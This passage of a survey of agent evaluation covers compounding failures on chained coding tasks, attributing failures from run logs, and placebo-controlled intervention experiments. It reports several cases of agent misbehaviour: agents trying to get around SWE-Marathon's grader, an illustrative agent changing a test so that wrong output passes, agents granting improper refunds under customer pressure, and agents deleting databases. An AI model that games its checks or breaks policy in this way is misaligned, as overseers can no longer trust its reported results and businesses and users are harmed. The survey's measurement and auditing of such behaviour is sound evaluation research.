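The horizon residual can't show how much an agent's failed work damages its later work, because each rᵢ counts only runs that passed all the earlier stages. Measuring that damage requires continuing to test after the first failure, as Jin and colleagues did. A positive residual can come from earlier work that passed its tests but was still harmful, or from a long transcript.

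### Two residuals from the same data

The published rates for GPT-5.5 allow a rough calculation of the residual. Its three oracle rates, 61.2%, 70.4% and 75.9%, multiply to 32.7%. It solved whole chains in 22.7% of sequential attempts, so the residual is ln(32.7 / 22.7), or 0.37. That would mean it solved about 30% fewer chains than the product of the oracle rates predicts.

But this calculation multiplies averages taken over many different chains. The oracle condition provides a better prediction. The agent attempts each bug separately there, so the share of chains in which it solves every bug estimates the product of the success probabilities within each chain, averaged over the chains. That share is 23.7%, so the residual is ln(23.7 / 22.7), or 0.04. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.33, so the data show no clear effect on whole-chain success.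 If the conversation is kept, the residual is about 0.12, also well within sampling error.

The oracle whole-chain rate is lower than the product of the averages, which suggests that failures were spread across chains. The way Jin and colleagues selected the chains could have caused this. Their reference model, Qwen3.7-Max, had to solve more than half of a chain's bugs from the oracle state, so it could fail at most one in a chain of three. Suppose a model attempted 100 chains of three bugs and failed one bug in each of 75 chains. It would solve 75% of the bugs, which predicts a whole-chain rate of 42% (0.75³), but it would solve only 25% of whole chains. The effect would be weaker for other models because they don't fail on exactly the same bugs as Qwen3.7-Max.

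The selection also favours the oracle condition, because the chains had to be mostly solvable from correct code, with no such requirement for code that an agent had changed. The gap between the two conditions may therefore be smaller on chains not selected this way.

### Failures blamed on the chain

Jin and colleagues call a failure a chain error if an agent fails a bug in the sequential condition but solves it in the oracle condition. In the scaffold setting that keeps the full transcript, they classed 318 of 663 failures on second and third bugs (48%) as chain errors, with a share of 43% for second bugs and 52% for third bugs. They conclude that the agents' accumulated changes, not the bugs themselves, caused about half of these failures.

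However, an agent may solve a bug in one run and fail to solve it in the next from the same starting code. Suppose every agent has a 60% chance of solving any bug, whichever code it starts from. If it fails a bug in the sequential condition, it still has a 60% chance of solving it in the oracle condition. On this measure, 60% of its failures would be chain errors, even though the earlier code has no effect. If the outcome is always the same for a given bug and starting code, chance produces no chain errors.

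Real agents fall somewhere between, so chance accounts for an unknown part of the 48%. Running each bug twice from the oracle state would show how large that part is. If agents solved 30% of their first-run failures on the second attempt, we would expect a share of 30% even if earlier code had no effect, and only the excess would be evidence of one. The sequential condition clearly does worse overall, so earlier code probably has some effect, but the 48% doesn't measure its size.

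Jin and colleagues found that in 40% of chain errors, the agent's work on the later bug broke a test that should have kept passing. In 34%, the agent produced no usable change or left the tests unable to run, and in 25% it failed to fix the bug but broke nothing else. Among the chain errors they could trace to a single shared file, missing changes outnumbered unnecessary ones by about nine to one.

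Some of the study's published numbers are hard to reconcile. The main results show a drop of 22.4 points from the oracle to the sequential condition. An appendix breaks the success rates down by each bug's source benchmark, averaged over the same models and scaffold settings, and the largest drop in any group is 9.9 points. No weighted average of the group drops can therefore reach 22.4 points. Weighting the groups by their number of chains gives success rates of about 57% in the oracle condition and 49% in the sequential condition.

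The count of failures also disagrees with the success rates. With the full transcript in view, agents solved 39.3% of second bugs and 27.7% of third bugs in the sequential condition. Across seven models and 97 chains, these rates imply about 900 failures, but the count is 663. Agents did worse in the sequential condition in every breakdown, but the drop on single bugs may be much smaller than in the headline figures. The two GPT-5.5 residuals depend on the same data and are equally uncertain.

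### Milestones on a growing codebase

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on larger pieces of work. They divided the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of changes that together deliver some function. The projects use five programming languages and have between 9 and 23 milestones each. Some milestones depend on others, so an agent receives a milestone only after submitting its work on the ones that milestone depends on.

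In the continuous setting, the agent works through all of a project's milestones on one copy of the code, and any mistakes it makes remain in the code. In the independent setting, it starts each milestone from the official version of the project. Agents scored above 80% in the independent setting, but the highest score in the continuous setting was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in the independent setting and 21.1% in the continuous setting.

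Deng and colleagues score each milestone by combining the share of required tests that the agent fixed with a measure of how few working tests it broke. These scores aren't success rates, so they don't predict success on a whole project. An agent that fixed 8 of 10 required tests and broke 2 tests that used to pass would score about 81% on a milestone it didn't finish. In the continuous setting, no agent fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones.

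The final score is also an average over milestones in both settings. Like the single-bug rates in the chains of bug fixes, it includes milestones that come after a failure, so it doesn't show how often an agent would complete an entire project. To predict that, evaluators would have to multiply the agent's chances of fully completing each milestone from its checkpoint, along the dependencies between milestones.

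Peng and colleagues add that software inferred some of those dependencies from the project's history. An agent that completed a milestone in a different but valid way might not need the same earlier work. The prediction could also be too low to be useful, because the average project has 14 milestones and an agent with an 80% chance of completing each one would finish about 4% of projects.

The drop from 80% to 38% is still good evidence that agents did much worse on code they had changed themselves. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate while the tests they broke accumulated. The best model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, and models released since may do better.

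### Related calculations on other benchmarks

No paper published by early December 2026 appears to report a horizon residual under that name. Peng and colleagues had put measuring one at the top of their research agenda, and suggested applying the method to an existing benchmark in which an agent's changes persist. Two studies report something close to it, and neither finds a positive residual.

The closer of the two is *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Postman, a company that makes tools for working with APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. It tests 19 models in 13 simulated sets of services, on requests such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a sensor reading. Each subtask is also a separate task, and the longest chains contain 20 subtasks.

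For each model and set of services, one study multiplied the success rates on the separate subtasks and compared the product with the success rate on the whole chain. On chains of two subtasks, both rates were about 84%. On chains of 20, the product was 41.4%, but the models' actual success rate was 74.4%. These figures leave out two sets of services that contained most of the chains no model ever passed.

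The models may have done better than predicted because the chains did not require every subtask. The grader checked only the final answer, the final state, and the earlier steps that later ones depended on. Successful runs on chains of 20 used a median of 14 calls to the agent's tools, fewer than one per subtask. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also think success was correlated, so a model that handled the early subtasks in a set of services usually handled the later ones. They conclude that independent errors don't explain failures on long chains. The data can't show how much of the gap comes from correlated success and how much from subtasks the models could skip. A grader that required all 20 subtasks would separate the two effects.

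Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They built 280 chains of 20 coding requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent starts each request in a new conversation, working from the code it left after the previous request, and never learns whether its work passed. Ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests when they did each one separately, but 51% of chains.

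Raising 95% to the 20th power gives about 36%, but agents completed 51% of chains, for a residual of about −0.35. They could exceed this simple prediction because the 51% counts any chain in which the final code passes all the tests, even if the agent broke something and repaired it later. Agents completed 39% of chains on a stricter measure, which requires every request to pass when the agent submits it and no passing test to break at any point.

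The 39% is close to the prediction, given how much small errors in the single-request success rate change the prediction. A rate of 94.5% predicts success on 32% of chains, and 95.5% predicts 40%. Cuadron and Gupta also find that compounding the per-request failure rate over 20 requests reproduces the strict figure but not the looser one.

But earlier mistakes made later requests harder. Agents failed about twice as often on a request when the code already contained a failure. This doesn't affect the strict measure, because a chain with one failure has already failed. As with GPT-5.5's bug fixes, mistakes an agent misses can seriously damage its later work even when the rate of perfect chains stays close to what compounding predicts.

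Cuadron and Gupta criticise the two earlier benchmarks for not separating two possible causes of such damage. Code may be hard to build on because an agent wrote it, or because it contains a mistake that nobody caught. To separate these, they had agents continue either from the original developers' code or from agent-written code that had passed every test. For every model, the success rates on the next request differed by less than 4 points between the two starting points.

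A gap of a few percentage points per request may still matter over 20 requests. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 94.8% of requests when it built on the developers' code and on 91.2% when it built on its own tested code. If these rates held at every request, it would complete 34% of chains on the developers' code and 16% on its own. It actually completed 50.5% on the strict measure, probably because difficult requests cluster in certain chains, so multiplying averages gives too low a figure. On the first attempt, 16% of the chains were completed by all ten models and another 16% by none. Calculating the residual accurately would require enough runs of each request to multiply success rates within each chain.

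### Limits of the method

Peng and colleagues stress that the residual describes one way of testing an agent, not a fixed property of the agent or the task. Two reasonable ways of dividing a task into stages could give residuals of opposite sign. In that case, they recommend that evaluators report the range and draw no conclusion about whether the agent does worse than expected. They also recommend that experts in the field write or review the stages, and they accept help from language models if evaluators test each pass condition against correct results.

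Peng and colleagues also warn that grading errors as common as those Datacurve found in inherited tests could obscure a small residual. The method suits coding and command-line tasks, but how well it works elsewhere is not yet known.

They name three findings that would seriously weaken their case. One is that the residual's sign keeps changing between reasonable choices of stages and checkpoints, with no principled way to choose among them. Existing benchmarks don't settle whether this happens. The estimates for GPT-5.5 were 0.37 and 0.04, and the estimates for the chains of 20 coding requests were negative or close to zero, depending on what counted as success. But none of these calculations used stages and checkpoints declared in advance for the purpose.

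Checkpoints seem practical to build for Python projects with good tests, since both studies of coding chains built theirs by replaying the developers' own changes. But these checkpoints might not be compatible with the work of an agent that solved the earlier stages differently.

The third would be that the residual adds nothing to the simpler comparison between an agent that starts from clean code and one that builds on its own. The chains of bug fixes are evidence against this, at least on one benchmark. The simpler comparison shows a large drop on single bugs, while the better of the two residuals for GPT-5.5 shows almost no loss on whole chains. Which result matters more to a company would depend on whether it can use each fix separately or only the complete set.

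## Reading the record of a run to find where it failed

Testing every stage from its own checkpoint takes hundreds of extra runs, whereas the record of a failed run already exists. The record lists in order what the model wrote, the commands it ran and their output. Engineers usually read these records first, and many published explanations of why agents fail are based on them.

Someone reading a run's record may want to learn where the run stopped, which step first went wrong, or why it did. In the earlier phone-number example, the run stopped when the web page failed its tests, but the first wrong step came two stages earlier, when the agent's storage code saved the numbers as integers, which dropped their leading zeros. The agent may have made that mistake because it hadn't learned that phone numbers can start with zero, lost track of an instruction about zeros, or copied the type of a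 neighbouring column.

The record of a run can show where it stopped, and a program can often find this point without a human reader. In *DeployBench*, where agents install research software, the agents ended 102 of the 181 failed runs by declaring the work finished. Wang, Qian and colleagues conclude that judging completion was the main problem. The count alone does not establish this, because an agent that had kept working might have found the fault and been unable to repair it.

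Reading the record can also show that a particular step was wrong, such as storing phone numbers as integers, which drops leading zeros. It is harder to establish whether that step caused the agent to fail the task, because that depends on what would have happened if the step had been right. It is harder still to establish why the model made the mistake. The model's written reasoning is evidence, but it may omit what actually influenced the choice. A complete record can at least rule out some reasons. If nothing the model received mentioned leading zeros, the mistake can't have come from failing to follow an instruction about them.

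### Predicting the decisive step

Failure attribution means identifying the step or component that caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made it a prediction task for systems in which several agents take turns on one job. Given the record of a failed run, a method must identify the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error.

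Under one definition, a mistake is decisive if the run would succeed after that action was replaced with a correct one, with the earlier steps left alone and the later steps corrected too. The earliest such mistake is the right answer. Taken literally, this means the right answer is always the first mistake in the run, even a harmless one, because every later mistake is corrected along with it.

The annotators used their judgement to look for the most severe mistakes that could directly lead to failure. Nobody tested these judgements by replacing an action and running the system again, so the labels are expert opinions about what such a test would show.

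The Who&When dataset has 184 failed runs from 127 systems, on general-assistant and web-research questions. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and their records have at most 10 steps. The other records come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling all the records. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

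Zhang and colleagues tried three ways for a language model, mainly GPT-4o, to find the error. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole record and names the agent and the step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers mistaken. In binary search, it decides which half of the record contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains. The table averages their results over short and long records, with and without giving the model the correct answer to the question.

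| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best results, 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step, came from different methods. Reading the whole record at once helped GPT-4o identify the agent, but its choice of step was then worse than a random guess. The best method for identifying the step was less than 3 percentage points better than guessing.

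Counts over many runs were more reliable. On the Magentic-One records, all three methods and the experts blamed the same agent most often. However, a method that tends to blame whichever agent acts most often could get the same result, which weakens this evidence.

### Results from late 2026

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on the Who&When task in October 2026. The best step accuracy was 52.4% on short records, by GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39.3% on long ones, by Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of long records. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long records, which would put the 95% interval for 39.3% at about 24% to 58%, so the ranking of the leading models is uncertain.

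Zheng and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the mistaken step from a model's internal activations. On short records, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named the right step at most 14.3% of the time when asked, but the probe found it 47.6% of the time. They infer that models' activations contain information about the error that is missing from their answers. But the probe was trained on experts' labels, so it may partly have learned which kinds of step experts tend to pick.

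Finding where a run failed is hard partly because the most conspicuous error may not be the first. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In one Who&When record, the agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page, and the later steps are failed attempts to recover. A method that scores each step separately may choose one of those attempts as the error instead of step 12.

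Their own method scores every step for signs of error, then passes part of each score back to the earlier steps that step drew on. It estimates those connections from a model's attention weights, which indicate how much each piece of text contributes to processing another. With a 9-billion-parameter model, it found the labelled step in 47.6% of short records and 34.5% of long ones. Even with these gains, a developer who goes straight to the named step in a long record will usually be looking at one the experts didn't choose.

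### When experts name different steps

Some of those supposedly wrong answers may be reasonable. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three specialists independently mark every step they thought had led to failure in 289 records. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three specialists, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one.

In and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different ideas of how the agents should have worked. In one of their examples, one reader expects the agents to search the web first and so faults an early decision to write code, while another accepts code as a legitimate start and faults a later step. Both can point to a real defect. Carelessness may also explain some of the disagreement, since readers spent an average of 31 minutes on each long record, but the specialists had to write down a reason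 and a better action for every step they marked.

Two readers can blame different steps for the same failure and both be right. In the phone-number example, the agent might notice the missing zero when it tests the web page and, instead of tracing the fault, change the test to accept the wrong number. Either correcting the storage code or investigating the failed test would have made the run succeed. A benchmark that accepts only the earlier step would count the later step as a wrong answer.

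Scores on Who&When therefore understate how often a model names a defensible step, though nobody knows by how much. A study by In and colleagues instead compared the models' rankings of suspect steps with a ranking based on how many specialists had marked each step. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long records and a random ranking scored 0.13. The models did much better than chance but were far from matching the specialists' ranking.

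### Agreement between judges

Many evaluators want to know what kind of failure occurred rather than which step caused it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, built a benchmark called HORIZON for this purpose. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and made the tasks progressively longer by adding steps or combining tasks. A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories:

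- changes in the environment that the agent missed or mishandled
- misunderstood or unclear instructions
- false assumptions
- planning errors
- catastrophic forgetting, where the agent ignores an instruction that is still in its context
- accumulation of earlier errors
- memory limitation, where information has dropped out of the context

To check the labels, Wang, Bai and colleagues compared the model with a human expert on 40 failed runs and reported a kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts who labelled 40 failed runs had a kappa of 0.61. If chance would produce 25% agreement, these figures correspond to identical labels on about 88% and 71% of runs. The model therefore agreed with one expert more than the experts agreed with each other. It might agree less with the other expert, and 40 runs are a small sample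 for checking the labels on thousands.

Even perfect agreement between labellers would show only that they apply the categories in the same way. In one of the benchmark's own examples of catastrophic forgetting, an agent shopping online first filters for new products, but after a long series of pages adds a refurbished one to the cart. Two readers who count any early instruction broken late in a run as forgetting would always agree on this label. But if the agent would choose the refurbished product just as often immediately after reading the instruction, the length of the run isn't the cause and both readers are wrong. A model that judges the same record by the same rule would repeat their mistake.

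Evaluators can use a complete record to tell some of the categories apart. For example, they can distinguish catastrophic forgetting from memory limitation by checking whether an instruction was still in the text the model received. The record can't show whether the agent would have obeyed the instruction in a shorter run, so evaluators have to test that by running the agent again with only the length changed.

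Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks and that better base models alone are unlikely to fix them. Their labels make this a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence is weaker for memory than for planning, because forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions together account for only 27.5% of the labelled failures. The share of failures in a category also doesn't show how many failures fixing that problem would prevent, because one run may have several faults.

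### Compressed runs in *SWE-Marathon*

Evaluators can also compare failed and successful runs to look for features that go with failure. In *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), no run that compressed its transcript succeeded, a result that Peng and colleagues discuss. The benchmark's 20 tasks include building a C compiler and rewriting Kubernetes, a large system for managing software services, in another programming language. The 1,300 runs used a median of 7.6 million tokens, far more than a model can view at once. The Terminus 2 scaffold dealt with this by summarising earlier work.

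Chance is a poor explanation for the failure of all 71 summarised runs. If each run had independently had the same 8.9% chance of passing as the runs without a summary, the probability of all 71 failing would be 0.911⁷¹, or about 1 in 750.

But the calculation doesn't show that summarising caused the failures. The summarised runs may already have been in trouble, and some tasks are both longer and harder than others. If each of the 71 runs had only a 2% chance of passing for these reasons, there would be about a 24% chance that all of them failed even if summarising did no harm.

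The choice of models could also contribute to a difference between summarised and unsummarised runs. Of the seven models that ran in Terminus 2, three had context windows of only about 200,000 to 260,000 tokens, while the other four had windows of a million. The three would need summaries sooner, so any weakness they had for other reasons would add to that difference.

Other results in the study suggest that struggling runs grow longer. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by tokens used, the fifth that used the fewest passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. On one task, translating a robot-control model between programming frameworks, failed runs used a median of 9.0 million tokens and successful runs used 2.2 million. *CompactionRL* (2026) switched compression on for the same trained models and found that it generally helped the base models,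 at least on shorter tasks.

### The order of the labels

Records can also mislead about which failure is most common, because a run with several faults usually gets only one label. Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read 746 failed runs, excluded crashes and unclear cases, and sorted the other 526 into five groups. When a run fit several groups, they assigned it to one by a fixed order of priority, with cheating first and running out of time last.

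Poor checking of its own work was the main label for only 21 of the 526 runs (4.0%), but GPT-5.5 flagged some weakness in checking in 524 of them. The same records could therefore support a report that poor checking explains almost none of the failures or that it is present in nearly all of them. The second figure is weak evidence about the cause, because Desai and colleagues don't report how often successful runs have the same weakness. If successful agents check their work just as badly, poor checking doesn't distinguish success from failure.

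*FDE-Bench*, in which agents configure services, has a similar problem even though its grader uses programs and no model's judgement. Readiness had the most failures, but Ding, Zhan and colleagues assigned each run to the first stage it failed, so more runs could fail at the earlier stages. The share of runs that failed among those that reached each stage gives a different picture:

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs that failed it | Share |
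|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 952 | 52 | 5.5% |
| Readiness | 900 | 110 | 12.2% |
| Behaviour | 790 | 97 | 12.3% |
| Conformance | 693 | 54 | 7.8% |

Readiness and behaviour are equally difficult by this measure. Readiness has more failures only because 110 more runs got that far.

The order is also partly a choice. A service has to build before it can become ready, but the grader checks behaviour and conformance side by side. A run that fails both counts as a behaviour failure. If evaluators counted such runs as conformance failures instead, the conformance total would rise above 54, and it would exceed the readiness total if at least 57 runs had failed both checks. The published totals don't show how many did.

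Stage counts also overstate what a repair would achieve. If evaluators fixed whatever kept the 110 services from becoming ready, some would still fail the later checks. If the repaired services passed at the same rate as those that did become ready, about 89 of the 110 would pass. The real number could be lower, because agents that fail at readiness may also have made mistakes that would fail the later checks.

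### What a pass mark hides

Reading records is most reliable for establishing whether something happened. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that different uses need different standards of proof. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, but showing that a behaviour makes agents fail requires accurate labels on both successes and failures. Kirgis and colleagues advise against claiming a cause without an experiment or something close to one.

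Kirgis and colleagues' main example is the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test that a do-nothing agent could partly pass. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively worse. Two language models then read the records without seeing the grader's verdict and judged whether each answer should have passed. Kirgis and colleagues checked the flagged tasks by hand.

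They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5, the chance that an agent passes a task five times out of five, from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models.

The evidence that the tasks were faulty comes from the hand checks, which found specific contradictions that other people can verify. The rise in the score isn't enough to show this. The two averages imply that agents had a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks, and removing any 25 tasks that agents almost never pass would roughly double the score. A reader who saw only the 20.8% could not have told a faulty task from a hard one.

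Records also show differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline whose customers often push for exceptions would want to know this before choosing between them.

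Records can reveal attempts to cheat among the failures, as well as unintended passes that inflate a score. In *SWE-Marathon*, an audit found that agents had submitted work designed to get around the grader in 132 of the 1,300 runs. GPT-5.5 did this in 26.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 attempts, so they scored zero, like honest failures. Some attempts may have left no trace, so the true rates could be higher.

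Such checks need a complete record. To decide whether an agent broke a rule, a reader needs all the instructions the agent received, which may come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deciding the purpose of the analysis first, and gives the example of reading security test records to check that the evaluation worked as intended.

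Critics object that records of long runs are too large for people to read, so evaluators must rely on language models whose judgements also need checking. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a specified behaviour in a record is much easier than carrying out the task, and costs less than running the agent many more times. They recommend testing the model's labels against human ones on records that were not used to write the labelling instructions. Their argument is stronger for behaviours that can be checked against a written policy, such as a forbidden refund, than for finding the decisive step in a failure. On Who&When, even the best models still miss the labelled decisive step in most long records.

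## Testing a suspected cause by changing one condition

Engineers can often form an idea of why an agent failed by reading the record of the run, but to test that idea they have to run the agent again under changed conditions. Suppose they read several failed attempts at the phone-number change and suspect that the agent loses track of an early instruction to keep leading zeros. They can test this with an intervention, which means deliberately changing one condition and keeping the rest the same. For example, they could repeat the instruction just before the agent writes the storage code.

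The engineers also need a matched control. If they compare the reminder with no message, an improvement might come from the interruption, which could prompt the agent to reread its work. In the control runs they should therefore insert a placebo, an irrelevant message of the same length, at the same point.

The engineers should also decide beforehand what to measure. The reminder should affect the storage code, so the best measure is whether that code keeps leading zeros. Success on the whole task is a less sensitive measure because the web page can still fail for other reasons. If the engineers instead checked 20 independent measures after the experiment, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% threshold, even if the reminder did nothing.

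If the reminder works, the engineers know that it prevents some failures, but not whether the agent had forgotten the instruction. The agent may have remembered the words but thought they applied only to the web page, and the reminder may have cleared up the misunderstanding. Repeating the instruction word for word would help to separate these explanations, because it adds no new information.

### A hint tested against a placebo

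*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) reports a full experiment of this kind. The researchers gave agents multi-step tasks in a simulated network. In the main task, an agent has to find a value, take 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then use the value. The task tests whether the agent can retain information, so a run is informative about that ability only if the agent found the value. Shao and colleagues use the term "exposure" for when a run reaches the point where the agent can first use the ability under test.

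Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 15, but poor memory could explain at most one of Flash's ten failures. In the other nine, Flash never found the value it needed to remember. It succeeded in 5 of the 6 runs where it did find the value, which is weak evidence that its memory is good, because the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%.

The first intervention gave the agent the value again late in the task. Only two of five matched pairs of runs reached that point in both conditions, and those two pairs succeeded with and without the reminder. The experiment provided almost no evidence about memory because so few runs got far enough to need it.

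Shao and colleagues then read the records and noticed that failing agents kept retrying one service when they should have been looking through others. They wrote a hint that explained which communication protocol each service used but didn't reveal the value or where to find it. The placebo had the same number of bytes and lines but no useful content. Both messages arrived after the agent's second completed command.

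They tested the hint on 92 newly generated versions of the task with eight intermediate actions. The agent attempted each version once with the hint, once with the placebo and once with no message. Before the experiment they fixed the messages, the order of the runs, the statistical test and the main outcome, which was exposure. Software errors in the test system ended five of the placebo runs, which left 87 complete pairs:

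| | Found the value with the placebo | Did not find it with the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value with the hint | 54 | 29 |
| Did not find it with the hint | 3 | 1 |

The hint raised exposure from 57 of 87 runs (65.5%) to 83 of 87 (95.4%). Shao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain this. The test ignores the 55 pairs where both runs had the same result. Of the other 32 pairs, 29 favoured the hint and 3 favoured the placebo. If the hint made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 390,000 experiments. Pairing also prevents differences in difficulty between versions from distorting the comparison.

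The original plan didn't cover runs that the test system had cut short. Before looking at the outcomes, the researchers decided to exclude them. The result would have been just as strong if all five missing placebo runs had found the value.

Success on the whole task rose from 64.4% to 94.3%. Across all three conditions, 205 of the 210 runs that found the value succeeded (97.6%). This is much better evidence that the agent could remember the value than the original 5 of 6.

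The placebo may have hurt the agent's performance. In the 85 versions with valid results for both conditions, the agent found the value 72.9% of the time with no message and 64.7% of the time with the placebo. This difference could be due to chance, but part of the hint's 30-point advantage over the placebo may come from the placebo distracting the agent. The hint's advantage over no message was about 23 points.

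### The same hint on a newer model

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same task versions, messages and limits. This time the hint did harm. The agent found the value in 90 of 91 runs with the placebo but in only 72 of 91 with the hint. The outcomes differed in 20 of the 91 pairs, and in 19 of those only the placebo run found the value. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 25,000 experiments.

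The newer model also failed at a different point. It found the value in almost every run without help, but it succeeded in only 90 of the 249 runs where it found it (36.1%). The study doesn't establish why. The agents might have forgotten the value or made mistakes in the intermediate actions. The limits may also have suited the newer model badly. For example, each response could contain at most 1,024 tokens, and the study didn't vary that limit.

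With the placebo, the older model finished 64.4% of its runs and the newer one 44.0%. These rates show that the newer model did worse overall, but not that it was better at finding the value and worse at the steps after that.

A diagnosis therefore applies to a particular model on a particular task at a particular date. Confusion about the network's protocols was a good explanation for Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures on this task. But if an engineer had built the hint into a scaffold on that basis, upgrading the model would have made the agent worse at finding the value. The date matters even when the model's name stays the same, because hosting companies can change the version they serve.

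### Three tasks that could not answer their own question

None of the study's three other tasks could test what Shao and colleagues had designed it to test. One was meant to show whether agents forget a value over a longer job. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in four of five short runs and two of five long ones, but the long version also required the agent to discover an additional route through the network. The agent found the value in all five long runs, got stuck at the additional search in three, and used the value correctly in the other two. Because the versions differed in two ways, the lower score can't be attributed to length.

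Another task tested whether agents give up on an approach that has stopped working. All 30 runs across two models and three versions succeeded, so there were no failures to explain.

The remaining task tested how agents respond to an unclear result. Two of its versions differ only if the agent tries the same approach again. The second attempt works in one version and gives another unclear result in the other. None of the 20 runs on these versions reached a second unclear result, because agents generally switched to another approach. The two versions were therefore the same task in practice, and more runs of the same kind would have been wasted.

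### Handing the agent correct information

Instead of testing one suspected obstacle, evaluators can give an agent the right answer to part of its job and measure how much that helps. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, did this with 1,243 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-Bench Pro. A program extracted five kinds of information from the official fixes and tests:

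- Reproduction tests, which fail on the current code and pass once the work is done.
- Regression tests, which pass now and must keep passing.
- Edit location, meaning the files, functions and lines that the official fix changes.
- Execution context, meaning the chain of function calls around the fault.
- API usage, meaning the functions that the official fix calls and how it calls them.

The researchers added this information to the agent's instructions and told it to trust what it received. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each agent could take up to 120 steps. The table gives the success rates by type of task, including refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

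| Information supplied | Bug fixes | New features | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 13.3% | 28.4% |
| Regression tests | 29.2% | 15.6% | 29.9% |
| Edit location | 37.1% | 21.6% | 39.0% |
| API usage | 37.7% | 21.2% | 50.0% |
| Execution context | 39.8% | 22.6% | 40.9% |
| Reproduction tests | 67.3% | 59.5% | 70.4% |

Some combinations of information helped much more than others. On the Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 solved 31.7% when given the execution context. Adding the edit location raised this to only 34.1%, probably because the chain of calls already shows roughly where the fault is. Adding the reproduction tests instead raised it to 79.1%. With all five kinds of information, agents solved at least 97% of tasks for each of the four model-benchmark pairs that Li and colleagues tested.

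The separate gains don't show what share of the failures each kind of information accounts for. On bug fixes they add up to 95.1 points, but the agents originally failed only 76.8% of those tasks. Any one of several kinds of information can make the same run succeed, and some runs need two kinds at once.

When supplying a piece of information raises success, the information helped in some runs that would otherwise have failed. This doesn't necessarily mean the agent is bad at finding the information, which may not have been available. For example, the reproduction tests come from the benchmark's grader, which may require a function name that the task description never gives, as OpenAI's audit found. An agent that sees the tests learns the name, so its success can rise because the description was incomplete. Even a better agent might be unable to guess the name without the tests.

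To investigate how agents used the tests, Li and colleagues replaced the test code with a plain-language list of requirements, and the contribution fell by only 4%. This suggests that the agents needed the requirements more than the code, but it doesn't show whether a capable agent could have worked out the requirements from the task description.

In a further experiment, a stronger model wrote reproduction tests without seeing the official ones, and a weaker model was given them. The weaker model's success rose by 19 to 28 points, compared with at most 14 for any other kind of information. The pair also outperformed the stronger model working alone. Agents can therefore work out some of the missing requirements. But when the weaker model wrote the tests itself, its success rose by at most 4%, so most of the gain depended on the stronger model's help.

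Supplying information also saves work. With the reproduction tests, agents opened an average of 4.4 files per task instead of 8.0 and ran 4.7 test commands instead of 11.5. Some runs may have succeeded because they had more steps left, and a higher step limit might have had the same effect. Agents might also trust information less when they find it themselves, so the gains are closer to an upper limit on what better searching could achieve than to a prediction.

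### Errors in the agent's visible history

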